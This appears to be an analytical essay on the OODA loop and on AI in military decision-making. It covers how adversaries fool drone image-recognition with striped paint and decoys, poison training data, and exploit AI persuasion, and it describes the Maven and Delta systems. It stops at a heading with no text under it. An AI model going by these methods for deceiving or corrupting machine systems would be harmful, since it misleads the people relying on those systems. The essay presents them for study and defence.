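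The loop came out of air combat. *Snowmobiles and Grand Ideals* (Brown and Osinga, 2025) contains transcripts of Boyd's lectures and a study by Frans Osinga, a retired Dutch air commodore, who traces the idea to a competition between two prototype fighters. Boyd's calculations of how quickly each could gain and lose energy had predicted a close contest, but the YF-16 won easily because it could switch between manoeuvres faster. Boyd called these switches "fast transients" and suggested that armies could win in the same way.

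In "Patterns of Conflict", Boyd wrote that to win, a side should work at a faster tempo than its opponent or, better yet, "get inside adversary's Observation–Orientation–Decision–Action time cycle or loop". According to Slightly East of New's *Deconstructing The Essence of Winning and Losing* (2025), the phrase "OODA loop" stands on its own on only five of the 319 slides Boyd made before his last briefing, and he defined it on none of them. Chet Richards, who wrote that piece, received a pencil draft of the loop diagram from Boyd in early 1995 and turned it into a computer graphic. The model that scholars now discuss therefore dates from 1995, although the phrase dates from the 1970s.

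### The full diagram

Air University's *Errata* reproduces the complete figure of the OODA loop, which a printing error had cut off in the 2018 edition. From left to right, its four parts are observation, orientation, decision and action. Arrows marked "feed forward" connect each part to the next, but several other lines matter just as much.

Observation includes outside information, unfolding circumstances and the effects of earlier actions. For the analyst studying a possible missile launcher beside a farm, the drone video is outside information. If a low pass by the drone makes the crew run for the trees, the analyst also observes the effect of an action by their own side.

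Orientation contains five elements, each connected to all the others:

- **Genetic heritage** covers inherited reactions, such as fear.
- **Cultural traditions** include a force's doctrine and habits as well as national culture.
- **Previous experiences** are what the person has lived through and trained for.
- **New information** is what has just arrived from observation.
- **Analyses and synthesis** are the breaking up and rebuilding of mental models from the 1976 essay.

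Two analysts can therefore see different things in the same picture. One who grew up among foresters may see a timber lorry, while one who was fooled by plywood decoys last month may see another decoy. A new radio intercept might change the first analyst's mind but not the second's. Boyd wrote in "Organic Design" that orientation shapes how people observe, decide and act, and that their present loops shape their future orientation.

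Richards recalls that Boyd worried about the arrows running from new information and previous experiences into genetic heritage. The worry was reasonable, since experience does not change a person's genes. Boyd eventually connected all the elements to one another with solid arrows. That made the figure simpler, but it no longer shows which influences are strong, weak or nonexistent.

The diagram labels a decision a "hypothesis" and an action a "test". A commander who orders a strike on the vehicle is betting that it is a launcher and that the missile will arrive before the vehicle leaves. Feedback runs from both stages to observation. After a strike, the staff look at the damage. A decision can also change what people observe before anyone acts on it. If the commander decides to wait until the vehicle is on the road, the staff will turn a sensor towards the road.

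The remaining two lines are labelled "implicit guidance and control". Slightly East of New's *The OODA Loop and Lean* describes them as running from orientation directly to observation and to action. For example, a trained analyst looks first at the ground behind the wheels, where a heavy launcher would leave deep ruts, without deciding to look there. A pilot who sees a missile's smoke trail turns hard at once, without comparing courses of action. Orientation has already linked the sight to the response, so the pilot skips the decision stage.

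Richards considers this the main point of the last briefing. It begins with the practices that people must "make intuitive within ourselves" to meet urgent and unpredictable demands. Nobody has time to train for everything, so the problem is how to choose these practices and when to replace them. On this reading, explicit decisions are mostly for situations where people have no ready response or doubt the one they have. The danger is that people may keep a habit after the conditions it suited have changed. For example, a hard turn may be a pilot's correct response to one type of missile but fatal against the next.

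### Getting inside an opponent's loop

Getting inside an opponent's loop means changing the situation before the opponent can respond to the last change, so that each response fits circumstances that no longer exist. Boyd expected this to waste the opponent's effort and to confuse people whose picture of events kept proving wrong, so that they hesitated or overreacted. He also expected units to stop working together once they no longer trusted one another's reports.

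Speed is one way to achieve this. In "Patterns of Conflict", Boyd advised shortening one's own time while stretching out the opponent's. A commander can stretch out the opponent's time with decoys, jamming or several simultaneous threats. Boyd's tactical advice was to go through the loop "more inconspicuously, more quickly, and with more irregularity" than the enemy. A side that always acts fast is predictable because, as Osinga points out, tempo is itself a pattern an opponent can learn.

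Speed matters less in larger operations. At the campaign level, Boyd wanted to create mismatches between the events an enemy sees or imagines and those it must respond to in order to survive. At the strategic level, he aimed to cut the enemy's connections among its own units and with allies and sources of information. An isolated headquarters may decide quickly and still be wrong, because no outside information corrects its view of the situation.

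### A worked example

Suppose side A is a launcher crew and side B is an artillery battery hunting it with a drone. Each cycle begins with a look at the situation and ends with an action, and the next starts immediately. A takes 4 minutes to look for drones, choose a new hiding place and move. B takes 6 minutes to find the launcher, confirm what it is, get permission and land shells on it. For simplicity, assume A moves instantly at the end of its cycle.

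| Minute | Side A | Side B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Hides at the farm and looks for drones | Sees the launcher at the farm |
| 4 | Moves to the quarry and looks again | Is still preparing to fire |
| 6 | Is still at the quarry | Shells the empty farm, then sees the launcher at the quarry |
| 8 | Moves to the wood and looks again | Is still preparing to fire |
| 12 | Moves to the bridge | Shells the empty quarry |

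Over 12 minutes, A acts three times on information that is 4 minutes old, and B acts twice on information that is 6 minutes old. A's information can be out of date too. Its move at minute 8 is based on what it saw at minute 4, so it doesn't account for the shells that fell at minute 6. But B misses both times because its information is out of date.

B could solve this by shortening its cycle to 3 minutes, so that its first shells would land while the launcher was still at the farm. B could also succeed at its current speed if it noticed that the crew always goes from the farm to the quarry and stays there for four minutes. It could then aim at the quarry from the start, and its shells would arrive at minute 6, while the launcher was there. B would have better orientation at the same tempo. A could protect itself by varying its route, which is why Boyd put variety alongside rapidity.

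In a variation of this example, B gives A a false picture by playing recordings of drone motors from the east. A's crew believes the drones are there and moves one kilometre west in every cycle, towards an ambush B has set three kilometres away. The crew reaches it at minute 12, after three moves. With B's slower cycle, it would have made only two moves by then and would still be a kilometre short.

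A faster cycle also gives the crew more frequent chances to notice the trick. If each look had the same chance of exposing it, a fast crew and a slow one would make the same number of wrong moves on average, and the fast crew would recover sooner. Speed does extra harm when the crew interprets every new observation through the same false belief. The crew then repeats the error until something outside, such as a warning from headquarters, stops it.

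### The evidence from air combat

Boyd's examples of getting inside an opponent's loop included the German defeat of France in 1940, an Israeli raid in 1976, and the success of American F-86 fighters against MiG-15s in the Korean War. Stephen Robinson, a critic of Boyd, writes in *The Korean War and the OODA Loop*, published by From Balloons to Drones, that the Korean case became the most prominent evidence for the theory. Writers usually report that the F-86s shot down ten MiGs for every loss, and Hammond still gave that ratio in 2018.

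The real ratio may have been far lower. *Non-Book Review*, a forum essay sympathetic to Boyd, says both sides wildly exaggerated their successes and a typical estimate is two to one. The F-86s did only slightly better than one to one against more experienced MiG pilots. If those figures are roughly right, much of the American advantage came from facing weaker pilots.

Even a true ratio of ten to one would not show that the loop explained it. According to Osinga, Boyd himself credited good training, a better view from the cockpit and the F-86's quicker changes of manoeuvre. A defender of the loop can fit all three causes into it, since the view helped pilots observe and the training helped them orient. The same facts also fit the simpler claim that better-trained pilots in a better-equipped aircraft tend to win. Choosing between these explanations would require comparing equally skilled pilots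 in aircraft that differed in only one respect, which combat records do not allow.

### Is it only a theory of speed?

In 1996, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff promised in *Joint Vision 2010* that American forces would achieve "OODA-loop dominance" by observing, orienting, deciding and acting much faster than their opponents. Many later writers repeat this idea. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process*, for instance, treats going through the loop faster than the enemy as one of Boyd's central statements, although it also calls orientation central to the theory.

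Critics answer that speed can be useless or harmful. Daniels (2021), in *Speeding Up the OODA Loop with AI*, argues that a faster decision is not necessarily better, and that a side can cycle so fast that its actions no longer relate to what the opponent is doing. It may do better to wait until acting brings the greatest advantage. Daniels adds that talk of "outpacing" an adversary's loop may lead people to assume that the adversary decides the same way they do.

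Boyd's defenders mostly agree with this and blame the simplified versions. Armed Forces Journal contrasts the popular circle with Boyd's own drawing and complains that people simplify ideas by cutting too much detail. Osinga notes that Boyd never drew the simple circle. Slightly East of New's *Speed versus Quickness* reports that Boyd came to see "quickness" as the crucial factor, because opposing loops interact and a focus on absolute speed can mislead.

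This defence is right about Boyd's later work but too generous to his earlier work. A slide from 1976 reads "He who can handle the quickest rate of change survives", and the first thing "Patterns of Conflict" recommends is a faster tempo. Slightly East of New's *Deep Dive into the OODA Loop* adds that Boyd was still describing a linear process of observing, orienting, deciding and then acting in 1989. The popular version is therefore a fair summary of one part of Boyd's work.

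### Does it fit large organisations?

Unlike a lone pilot, an army has thousands of people who observe different things and make decisions at the same time. According to Brown and Osinga's summary, Major J. P. Storr asserted that there are no OODA loops, because real command processes look markedly different and many of them run at once. Daniels also doubts that the loop applies beyond one-on-one combat. When several loops run at different paces and depend on one another, there are more places where something can go wrong, and a single diagram explains less of what happens.

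Osinga replies that Boyd expected this. In "Patterns of Conflict", each level of an army has its own cycle, and higher levels have longer cycles because they have more to observe and control. The faster cycles of the lower levels should fit within the slower, larger ones above. A launcher crew might work in minutes, its battalion in hours and its corps in days. The levels stay coordinated because the superior says what to achieve and the subordinate chooses how, an arrangement Boyd took from the German army and compared to a contract. With shared training and trust, they need to tell each other less.

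So Storr's objection does not show that Boyd overlooked large organisations. But the diagram shows only one orientation, and it does not explain what happens when a battalion and its corps orient differently. Suppose the battalion believes the enemy is retreating and the corps believes the retreat is a trap. Boyd advised commanders to listen to suggestions and criticism from below, and to bring together people with varied backgrounds but a common outlook. This is sensible advice about leadership, but it does not help predict which belief will prevail, how long the disagreement will last or what harm it will do.

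### Can anyone test it?

Brown and Osinga set out the scientific objections to Boyd's work. Boyd did not test hypotheses, relied on secondary histories and tended to look for confirmation. Some critics call the work pseudoscience because it applies theorems from mathematics and physics to human conflict. Osinga answers that eminent scientists, including the Nobel laureates Ilya Prigogine and Murray Gell-Mann, also carried ideas across fields. That explains why Boyd thought the method respectable, but it does not make the inference valid. Gödel's theorem is about formal systems and does not imply that a headquarters will misjudge its enemy, though the practical advice to seek outside information does not depend on the theorem.

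The charge that Boyd picked only convenient cases is partly unfair. His slide on guerrilla wars lists failures as well as successes, including Greece in 1944–49 and Malaya in 1948–60. According to a note, the governments in Malaya and in the Philippines in 1946–54 took particular care to avoid casualties and protect the population. This supports Osinga's view that Boyd's theory covers much more than speed. It also shows how hard the theory is to refute, because a supporter can attribute the faster side's victory to getting inside the enemy's loop, and its defeat to poor orientation or to an opponent who had won over the population.

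A testable version of the OODA loop would need predictions stated in advance. Researchers could run the same war game many times with teams of similar skill, delaying one team's reports by two minutes in some games and giving it accurate but incomplete reports in others. Before they knew who had won, they would measure how long each team took to complete the loop and how accurately it understood the situation. If fast teams with a poor understanding usually beat slow teams with a good one, the popular version of the loop would look right. If they usually lost, the evidence would favour the defenders' emphasis on orientation. Without such measurements, the OODA loop is best used as a checklist of where a decision can go wrong.

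## How can an adversary attack the decisions of people who work with AI?

An opponent can also use the OODA loop to choose what to attack. They can falsify what a headquarters observes or flood it with information, distort how people and software interpret it, delay or divide the people who must decide, and disguise the results. AI adds a target at every stage, because misleading the software may also mislead whoever relies on it. Experiments show that conversational AI can change people's opinions and some of their actions, and that people keep following bad AI advice when nobody tells them how it turned out. There is much less evidence about how far such attacks have changed decisions in war.

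NATO's Chief Scientist writes that cognitive warfare can affect a commander's decision by targeting the OODA loop, and that it may target artificial as well as human cognition. Artificial cognition here means software that does mental work otherwise done by people, such as recognising a vehicle. US deception doctrine normally treats enemy sensors as a way to get false information to a commander, not as the target. Ryan, a retired Australian general, and Singer, an American strategist, predict in *The Future of Deception in War* (2025) that deception will increasingly target the commander's algorithms too.

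### Attacks at each stage

| Stage | What the attacker wants | Human weakness | Machine weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observe | False reports, or too many | Limited attention | Decoys and manipulated inputs |
| Orient | A wrong interpretation | Preference for whatever fits existing beliefs | Corrupted, outdated or incomplete training data |
| Decide | Delay or division | Doubt, fatigue, distrust of colleagues | Rankings that shift with a false input, dependence on networks |
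| Act and check the result | A mistaken view of what the action achieved | Eagerness to see success | False results that return as training data |

According to Ryan and Singer, Russia sends dozens of decoy drones towards Ukraine almost every night to overwhelm air defences and confuse the people choosing targets. Software can follow more radar tracks than a tired crew, but it may give the same wrong label to every decoy that resembles a real drone. The Modern War Institute's *False Targets, Real Survivability* argues that even crude decoys are useful against a well-equipped enemy, whose processing power and staff are still limited.

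Some disguises work on machines but hardly at all on people. In 2026, RFE/RL, a US-funded broadcaster, reported that Russian forces were painting trucks with vivid stripes to confuse the software in Ukrainian drones. Such software learns from labelled images, so it may fail to recognise a truck that looks unlike any of them. Todd Humphreys, an engineer at the University of Texas, told the broadcaster that a person could easily see through the paint. In 2023, Russia put tyres on the wings of parked aircraft, and a US Central Command official later said that this made it hard for many computer vision models to identify a plane. Both attempts are documented and their mechanism is plausible, but nobody quoted in the RFE/RL report said how many trucks the stripes had saved.

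At the orientation stage, the attacker can often exploit what the target already believes without changing what the target observes. A CIA research project in 1981 drew up ten maxims of deception, the first of which is that maintaining an opponent's belief is easier than changing it. For example, once analysts have learned from plywood launchers to expect decoys, the attacker could park a real launcher in the open and they might dismiss it as another decoy.

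Software's training data and settings are roughly equivalent to orientation, because they determine how it interprets a new input. An attacker who corrupts the training data may cause errors that appear only months later, on inputs that look normal. Gaps in the data can cause similar errors without any tampering.

At the decision stage, an attacker has to choose between making the enemy unsure and making it confidently wrong. Ryan and Singer call these A-type and M-type deception. The CIA maxims recommend the second where possible, because a commander who feels certain will commit forces to the wrong place. A staff therefore can't treat its own confidence as a sign that nobody is deceiving it. Attackers can also delay decisions by cutting connections. In the first hours of the 2022 invasion, a Russian cyberattack disabled modems on the Viasat satellite network, which provided internet access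 to tens of thousands of people in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. If a headquarters' planning software needs such a link, losing the link would disable the software as well as interrupt messages.

After the target acts, the attacker wants it to misread the result. From the air, a burning plywood launcher can look like a real one, so the staff may cross a launcher off their list while the real one is still in the woods. If someone labels the image "launcher destroyed" and engineers train the next version of the software on it, that version will be worse at telling launchers from decoys. According to the CIA maxims, deceivers also depend on feedback, because they need to know whether the target believes the story. A headquarters that hides its reaction makes their work harder.

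### How the error reaches a person

Suppose the software labels a decoy beside the farm as a launcher. An analyst with ten minutes can open the video and notice that the ground behind the wheels has no ruts, but one with thirty seconds may accept the label. The next officer sees a launcher that an analyst has confirmed, so the error looks more credible than it did when only the software had made it.

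This check only works for things the software has flagged. In the earlier example, nobody looks at the 9,891 unflagged vehicles, one of which is a launcher. An analyst who can see through striped paint can't help if they never see the truck. The analyst could also check 100 unflagged vehicles at random, but would have only about a 1% chance of finding the missed launcher. Random checks are better at revealing a widespread trick. If the enemy had painted 500 of the unflagged vehicles, the sample would contain about five of them.

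People can also learn from experience that a system is unreliable, but only if they find out when it was wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants answered 30 difficult questions on subjects such as physics and probability. They then discussed five of them with a chatbot, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to argue for the right answer always, half the time or never.

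When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they relied on the consistently accurate chatbot 67% of the time and the consistently wrong one 21%. Without this feedback, the wrong chatbot persuaded them 48% of the time and the accurate one 38%. The researchers interpret the two as equally persuasive. Participants in the first experiment were psychology students, and officers who know their subject may do better. But officers often get feedback late, and an enemy may falsify it. The results suggest that an enemy who hides the effects of strikes could keep a staff trusting software that has stopped working.

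### People as a security measure

NATO's Science and Technology Organization held a symposium, HFM-377, on meaningful human control in information warfare in Amsterdam on 21 and 22 October 2024. Meaningful human control is the contested standard that a person's control over force must be informed and effective, not merely formal. The symposium drew contributions from 180 participants in 28 countries. According to the summary in NATO STO's *Meaningful Human Control in Information Warfare*, human control is no longer only a philosophical matter, because armed forces need it to interpret data and coordinate their actions. The summary calls for ways to measure this control and warns that human factors could become "the first victim of speed (again)".

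In the symposium paper *Human-AI Collaboration in Cognitive Warfare*, Kosack and Krüger (2025) argue that human control can make a system more secure as well as more ethical. Their example is an imagined warning system for disinformation. Software collects suspicious posts, gathers information about the accounts behind them, compares the results with patterns from known campaigns and raises an alert if enough features match.

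Kosack and Krüger see two weaknesses in a fully automatic warning system. An opponent could stage crude campaigns that persuade nobody but set off alerts, until officials ignore the system. And a system set to monitor known adversaries will monitor everyone else less closely. They would therefore have software collect the data but let experts redirect the search and decide whether to raise an alert. A person can judge whether a campaign is plausible enough to fool anyone, and may know about a very recent event that the software's data doesn't yet include.

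The proposal makes sense, but nobody has tested it, and the experts would themselves become a target. If checking an alert takes 10 minutes, an operator can check 48 in an eight-hour shift, so 200 false alerts would use up more than four shifts. Kosack and Krüger acknowledge that operators short of time may approve the results without checking them, and that automation bias, or relying on a machine more than its accuracy warrants, could cancel the benefit.

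### Two documented cases

Before its 2024 offensive into Russia's Kursk region, Ukraine moved many troops to neighbouring Sumy, supposedly to defend it but in fact to carry out the assault. Ryan and Singer write that Ukraine also encouraged both Russia and Ukraine's own allies to keep believing that it could not attack on a large scale. The attempt to deceive is well documented, and the attack surprised Russia despite the drones and satellites watching the front. It is unknown how much the cover story contributed to the surprise. Russian commanders may have dismissed the build-up because of their own assumptions, and only their records could show how they interpreted it.

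The other case concerns civilians. On 13 April 2024, a man killed six people at a shopping centre in Sydney. Social media accounts, some of them pro-Kremlin, falsely named a local student as the attacker. van Diggelen, Aidman and colleagues (2025), in another paper from HFM-377, report that the student faced online abuse for about 14 hours, that the student's name received 72,000 mentions, and that the broadcaster 7 News repeated the claim. They think the episode showed signs of a coordinated operation, though the forensic evidence they cite is preliminary.

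The number of mentions measures how much attention the story got, not how many people believed it, because many of the posts were trying to correct it. The broadcaster's mistake is better evidence of an effect, because a newsroom made a wrong decision. Some of the accounts that had spread the claim later apologised for trusting the mainstream media, where the online rumour had appeared to be independently confirmed.

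### How persuasive is AI?

The largest experiments on AI persuasion concern politics. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 large language models try to change the views of 76,977 British adults on 707 issues. Participants rated their agreement with political statements before and after a conversation averaging nine minutes, and the researchers compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

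A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model, and 36% to 42% of the conversation's effect remained a month later. Telling the models to use facts and evidence worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling them to be persuasive. Across 466,769 claims checked for accuracy, the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

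Adapting the argument to the individual added less than one point. This is evidence against the fear, common in writing on cognitive warfare, that AI persuades mainly by tailoring its arguments to each person. In the port example, a model that gave all 800 dockers the same detailed argument might do almost as well as one that studied each of them. Once trained to persuade, a small model that could run on a laptop was also about as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o, so an attacker might not need the resources of a large state.

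AI can persuade people to act as well as change their opinions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports on 17,950 responses from 14,779 British adults. Participants who talked with an AI that urged them to sign a real petition were more likely to sign than those who talked with one about something neutral, by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in the other. The approaches that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures, and the effect on behaviour was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. An adversary who wants dockers to refuse a cargo might therefore gain more by mobilising those who already oppose the war than by converting the rest.

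*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports that seven leading models changed attitudes more than standard campaign advertisements did. But survey participants are paid for their attention, and the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* notes that it is unclear whether people would choose to have such long conversations outside a study. Signing a petition is also much less risky than disobeying an order, and none of these experiments tested military staff.

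### Defences and the evidence for them

**Independent sources.** Another CIA maxim is that deception becomes harder as the target gains more channels of information, but that people believe a deception more readily when the deceiver controls several of those channels. The value of more sources therefore depends on whether they can be wrong separately. In the launcher example, about one flag in twelve is correct. Suppose a radar confirms 90% of the flagged launchers and wrongly confirms 10% of the other flagged vehicles. It will confirm about 8 launchers and 10 other vehicles, so a confirmed flag is correct about 45% of the time. If a third source with the same accuracy and unrelated errors also confirms the flag, this rises to 88%. If the third source is an agent repeating what the radar crew said, the figure stays at 45%, though the staff may act as if it were 88%.

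A report on AI by NATO's Chief Scientist says that combining several sources gives a better picture than relying on one, but that current processes cannot automatically detect circular reporting, in which the same claim comes back by several routes. A good decoy can also create false agreement between sources by fooling a camera and a radar at the same time.

Provenance checks, which trace where a report came from, help a staff count its sources correctly. But labelling the origin does little on its own to protect readers. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 British adults talked with a chatbot that argued for a policy. Opinion moved by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without a label and by 13.1 points with a prominent "AI-generated" label. Nearly everyone already knew they were talking to a machine. The change fell to 6.3 points when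 participants were also told the chatbot's aim and instructions.

Labels giving a model's country of origin seem no better. *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026) told some participants that a model came from an American company and others that it came from a Chinese one, and the label did not change how persuasive the model was. A hostile service will not disclose its aims, so a staff would have to work out for itself what the source of a report wants.

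**Training.** In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested a one-paragraph warning that language models can be told to persuade and may present information selectively. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, the warning cut the AI's effect on attitudes by 48% without significantly reducing trust in generative AI overall. But participants read the warning just before the conversation, so the study cannot show how long the protection lasts. It also did not test whether people became more resistant to accurate advice. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) found that AI help made people believe less misinformation but did not give them a lasting ability to spot it. Reminders at the moment of use may therefore work better than an annual course.

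In **adversarial testing**, a force tries to mislead its own systems before an enemy does. The HFM-377 summary recommends testing AI repeatedly in operational settings, with users, engineers and scientists working together from the start, but reports no results. The striped trucks suggest that testing has to be continuous. Humphreys expects engineers would need thousands of new images to retrain the software, after which Russia could change the pattern. Making software more tolerant of disguises is also risky. Geert De Cubber, a robotics specialist at Belgium's military academy, warned that software trained to find military buses should not start classifying school buses as military.

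A commander can assign an officer to argue that the current picture is false. Van Diggelen and colleagues want software to do something similar, by giving explanations that provoke critical thinking instead of merely persuading the user that the advice is right. The evidence that such disagreement helps is indirect. When Rauchfleisch and Jungherr told people the chatbot's aim, those people argued back more and changed their views less, but the researchers measured the arguing afterwards, so they cannot say that it caused the resistance. Jones and colleagues found that people who scored high on "need for cognition", a measure of how much they enjoy effortful thinking, resisted persuasion best.

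Disagreement also takes time, and the enemy may want delay. A fair test would give similar staffs the same mixture of true and false reports in a war game and appoint a dissenter in half of the staffs. It would record how long each staff took, how many false reports it accepted and how many true ones it rejected. If the dissenters made their staffs reject true reports as often as false ones, appointing them would help the enemy.

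## How do people and AI systems divide the work of deciding?

In current military systems, software mostly finds and sorts possible targets, while people confirm what they are and authorise attacks. People formally make every important decision, but they choose from what the software shows them, so it influences the outcome more than the phrase "human in the loop" suggests. The extent of this influence depends on design details, such as which options a list leaves out and whether an officer has time to check the information behind it.

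### Designing the team

Designers of human-machine teams have to decide who does which tasks, who may overrule whom, what information each side has about the other's reasoning, and how all this changes under pressure.

One way to divide the work is to list what machines and people each do well and assign tasks accordingly. Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025), most of them at the US Army Research Laboratory, consider this too limiting. They would assign each task according to its complexity, the time available and the certainty of the information. For instance, software might count the lorries in a satellite image while an analyst works out why so many have gathered near a school. Madison and colleagues also suggest that software could eventually prepare orders and plans with little oversight, while people keep the critical decisions. That boundary may be hard to hold, because a plan contains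 many small decisions about routes and timings, and an officer who signs forty pages that nobody on the staff wrote may miss an important one.

In most designs, a person can reject what the software proposes. It is less clear when software should overrule a person. *Interactive OODA Processes for Operational Joint Human-Machine Intelligence*, a NATO conference paper by Blaha, discusses a future fighter jet that monitors both itself and its pilot and can detect when the pilot is about to pass out from lack of oxygen. An unconscious pilot can't approve anything, so there is a good case for letting the aircraft level its own wings. The case for letting it release a weapon is much weaker, because nobody can undo the release.

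Team members have shared mental models when they understand one another's roles, capabilities and intentions in similar ways. Armies deliberately build these models through briefings. In a confirmation briefing, subordinates restate the mission and the commander's intent, and in a back briefing they explain how they will carry out the mission and what could go wrong. A language model can also restate a mission, but its answer is weaker evidence of shared understanding because it may not reflect how the software will later rank targets. Testing the software on cases with known answers is probably a better check.

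Calibrated trust means relying on software only as far as its accuracy warrants in the conditions at hand. Suppose a program labels vehicles correctly 90% of the time in clear weather and 60% in fog, while an analyst working alone manages 80% in both. If half the days are foggy, an analyst who always follows the program will be right 75% of the time, one who never follows it 80%, and one who knows to follow it only in clear weather 85%. According to *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), soldiers of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used this kind of judgement when they switched off algorithms whose accuracy had dropped and asked developers to improve one that had got worse as the weather changed.

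A sensible division of work can break down under pressure. In *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, Maathuis and Cools (2025) simulated an officer and an AI adviser who have an hour to judge whether a cyberattack on a city's air defences would do excessive harm to civilians. The AI gains authority at a rate of 0.45 times the officer's trust, plus 0.35 times the pair's shared awareness of the situation, minus 0.25 times the uncertainty. At the start, trust is 0.40, awareness 0.25 and uncertainty 0.35, so the rate is 0.18 and the AI's authority grows. The arrangement worked for the first half hour. Trust then collapsed too fast for the oversight rules to reduce the AI's authority gradually, and the AI lost its authority abruptly.

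The simulation used hypothetical numbers and no human participants, so it can't show how real staffs behave. One of its equations also looks wrong, because as printed it lowers the officer's workload when the AI has less authority, even though somebody has to do the work the AI gives up. In a real headquarters, an abrupt handover would probably add to people's work just when they were busiest.

Handing control to software seems to work better when the task is narrow. Some Ukrainian drones can hold their aim on a target that a person has already chosen. Modern War Institute's *Borrow What Works* (2026), by US Army pilot James Andreasen, reports that experienced drone pilots often prefer to fly the final attack themselves because they hit more often, and use automatic tracking when the radio link begins to fail. The software then takes over for only seconds, and the pilot knows what it is supposed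 to do.

### Is a tool a teammate?

Blaha wants intelligent machines to act as "true teammates" that reason independently and sometimes direct people, instead of as subordinate tools. One objection is that a teammate shares the team's goals and is accountable for failures. A sergeant who mistakes a farm for a missile site knows that an inquiry may follow, while a program faces no such consequences. Calling software a teammate may also encourage people to trust it as they would a colleague, who can usually say when a job is beyond them.

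A defender of the term can reply that "tool" is misleading too. Unlike a hammer, software may change its priorities as data arrive, interrupt people or wait for an answer, and a staff needs to predict what it will do. Researchers have long studied such problems in human teams.

Both the objection and the reply can be right, because the objection is about responsibility and the reply is about coordination. Designers can use research on teams while the law and the chain of command treat the software as equipment. Blaha suggests that if machines are to be equal teammates, they should share responsibility for failing to tell operators what they need to know. In practice, only the people who designed, bought or used the machine can bear that responsibility.

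### The machine OODA loop

Blaha adds a second OODA loop for the machine alongside Boyd's human one. The machine observes through sensors and data feeds. It orients by combining new information with what it has stored or learned, and it may make several decisions at once. Its actions mostly change its own processing or the user's display, though it can also turn a camera or move a vehicle.

The machine's orientation has five elements, like Boyd's. "New information" and "analyses and synthesis" keep their names. Chip architecture replaces genetic heritage, the operating system replaces cultural traditions, and "machine intelligence", which includes trained algorithms and databases, replaces previous experience. The comparison between operating systems and culture is weak, because the same image-recognition program should label a picture the same way on two operating systems but may label it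 differently after training on different images.

Blaha then adds a sixth element, models of the human operator, which would let the machine predict what the operator will do or need next. Blaha sees this as an advantage that only machines can have, because nobody can program a person to reason like a machine. Blaha also sees it as something forces could use against an enemy's decisions.

The two loops can exchange information in two ways:

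- **Concurrent loops** run independently. A message from one side enters the other's observe stage as one input among many, and may wait there until the other side next looks. A drone that is out of contact over enemy territory works this way until it returns.
- **Integrated loops** are more tightly connected. What the machine does becomes what the person observes, and the person's clicks and commands become what the machine observes. Satellite operators work this way because they see the satellite's surroundings only through software. If the operator leaves, the joint loop stops, unless the machine can carry on alone without whatever the operator would have told it.

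In both arrangements, the two sides exchange messages and actions but keep separate orientations. Boyd thought teams worked smoothly because shared experience gave their members a common orientation. An analyst and a program can agree on the label "launcher" for different reasons, and the difference will go unnoticed. Blaha therefore wants people to see the machine's decisions as well as its actions. In the farm example, a display might read "launcher 80%, timber lorry 15%, ground behind wheels not visible", which would give an analyst more to work with than the single word "launcher".

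Either the person or the machine can fall out of the loop. The person may misjudge what the machine is doing, and the machine may miss a message or reason correctly from a wrong model of the person. For example, it might interpret an officer's silence as consent when the officer is on the telephone. Blaha offers the scheme as a way to think about such failures but did not test it.

### What fielded systems do at each stage

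The US Maven Smart System and Ukraine's Delta both connect the people who find targets with those who attack them.

| Stage | Software in Maven | Software in Delta | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observe | Combines feeds and puts boxes around possible targets | Combines feeds and flags probable vehicles | Choose feeds and review detections |
| Orient | Looks for patterns and answers questions about documents | Keeps a history of each object on a shared map | Confirm what an object is and what it means |
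| Decide | Ranks the forces that could strike a target | Shows the target to authorised users nearby | Choose the target and weapon, and authorise the attack |
| Act | Passes on the order and shows video of the result | Records the strike; separate drone software may hold the aim | Carry out the attack and assess the damage |

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017, when its drones were recording more video than its analysts could watch. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* (2026) describes the project's main software platform, built largely by Palantir. US Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Image-recognition models search satellite pictures and drone video and draw a yellow box around each possible target, and a person checks the label. When the user selects a target, an algorithm proposes and ranks the aircraft or other forces that could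 strike it. The user can compare these options by time to strike, distance and fuel, then order the attack and watch the result on the same screen.

Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first led Project Maven, said that analysts used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. If that is roughly right, software that halved the gathering would leave about half the day for analysis. Commanders could use that time to examine each target more carefully or to process more targets. US forces struck more than a thousand targets with Maven's help in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, which suggests that commanders have at least processed more targets.

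Language models, a newer part of Maven, answer questions, suggest courses of action and look for patterns in thousands of detections. An unnamed US intelligence official credited them with a fivefold increase in targeting speed, on top of a tenfold increase from image recognition. Together, these would make targeting fifty times faster, but this is one official's estimate and does not cover accuracy.

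Maven used Anthropic's Claude as its language model until at least early 2026, when a contract dispute led the Pentagon to designate the company a supply-chain risk. According to CSIS, this required Pentagon suppliers to remove Claude from products for their defence work, though Anthropic challenged the designation in court. When a model is replaced, officers who have learned where the old one tends to go wrong must learn where the new one does.

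Harper (2026) reported in September, in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, that more than 100,000 people now use the system, up from about 20,000 in May 2025. It has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems, according to Croxton (2026) in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*. Poland signed a contract for it in November 2026, according to Adamowski (2026) in *Poland picks Palantir's Maven to power military decision-making with AI*.

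### Twenty people instead of two thousand

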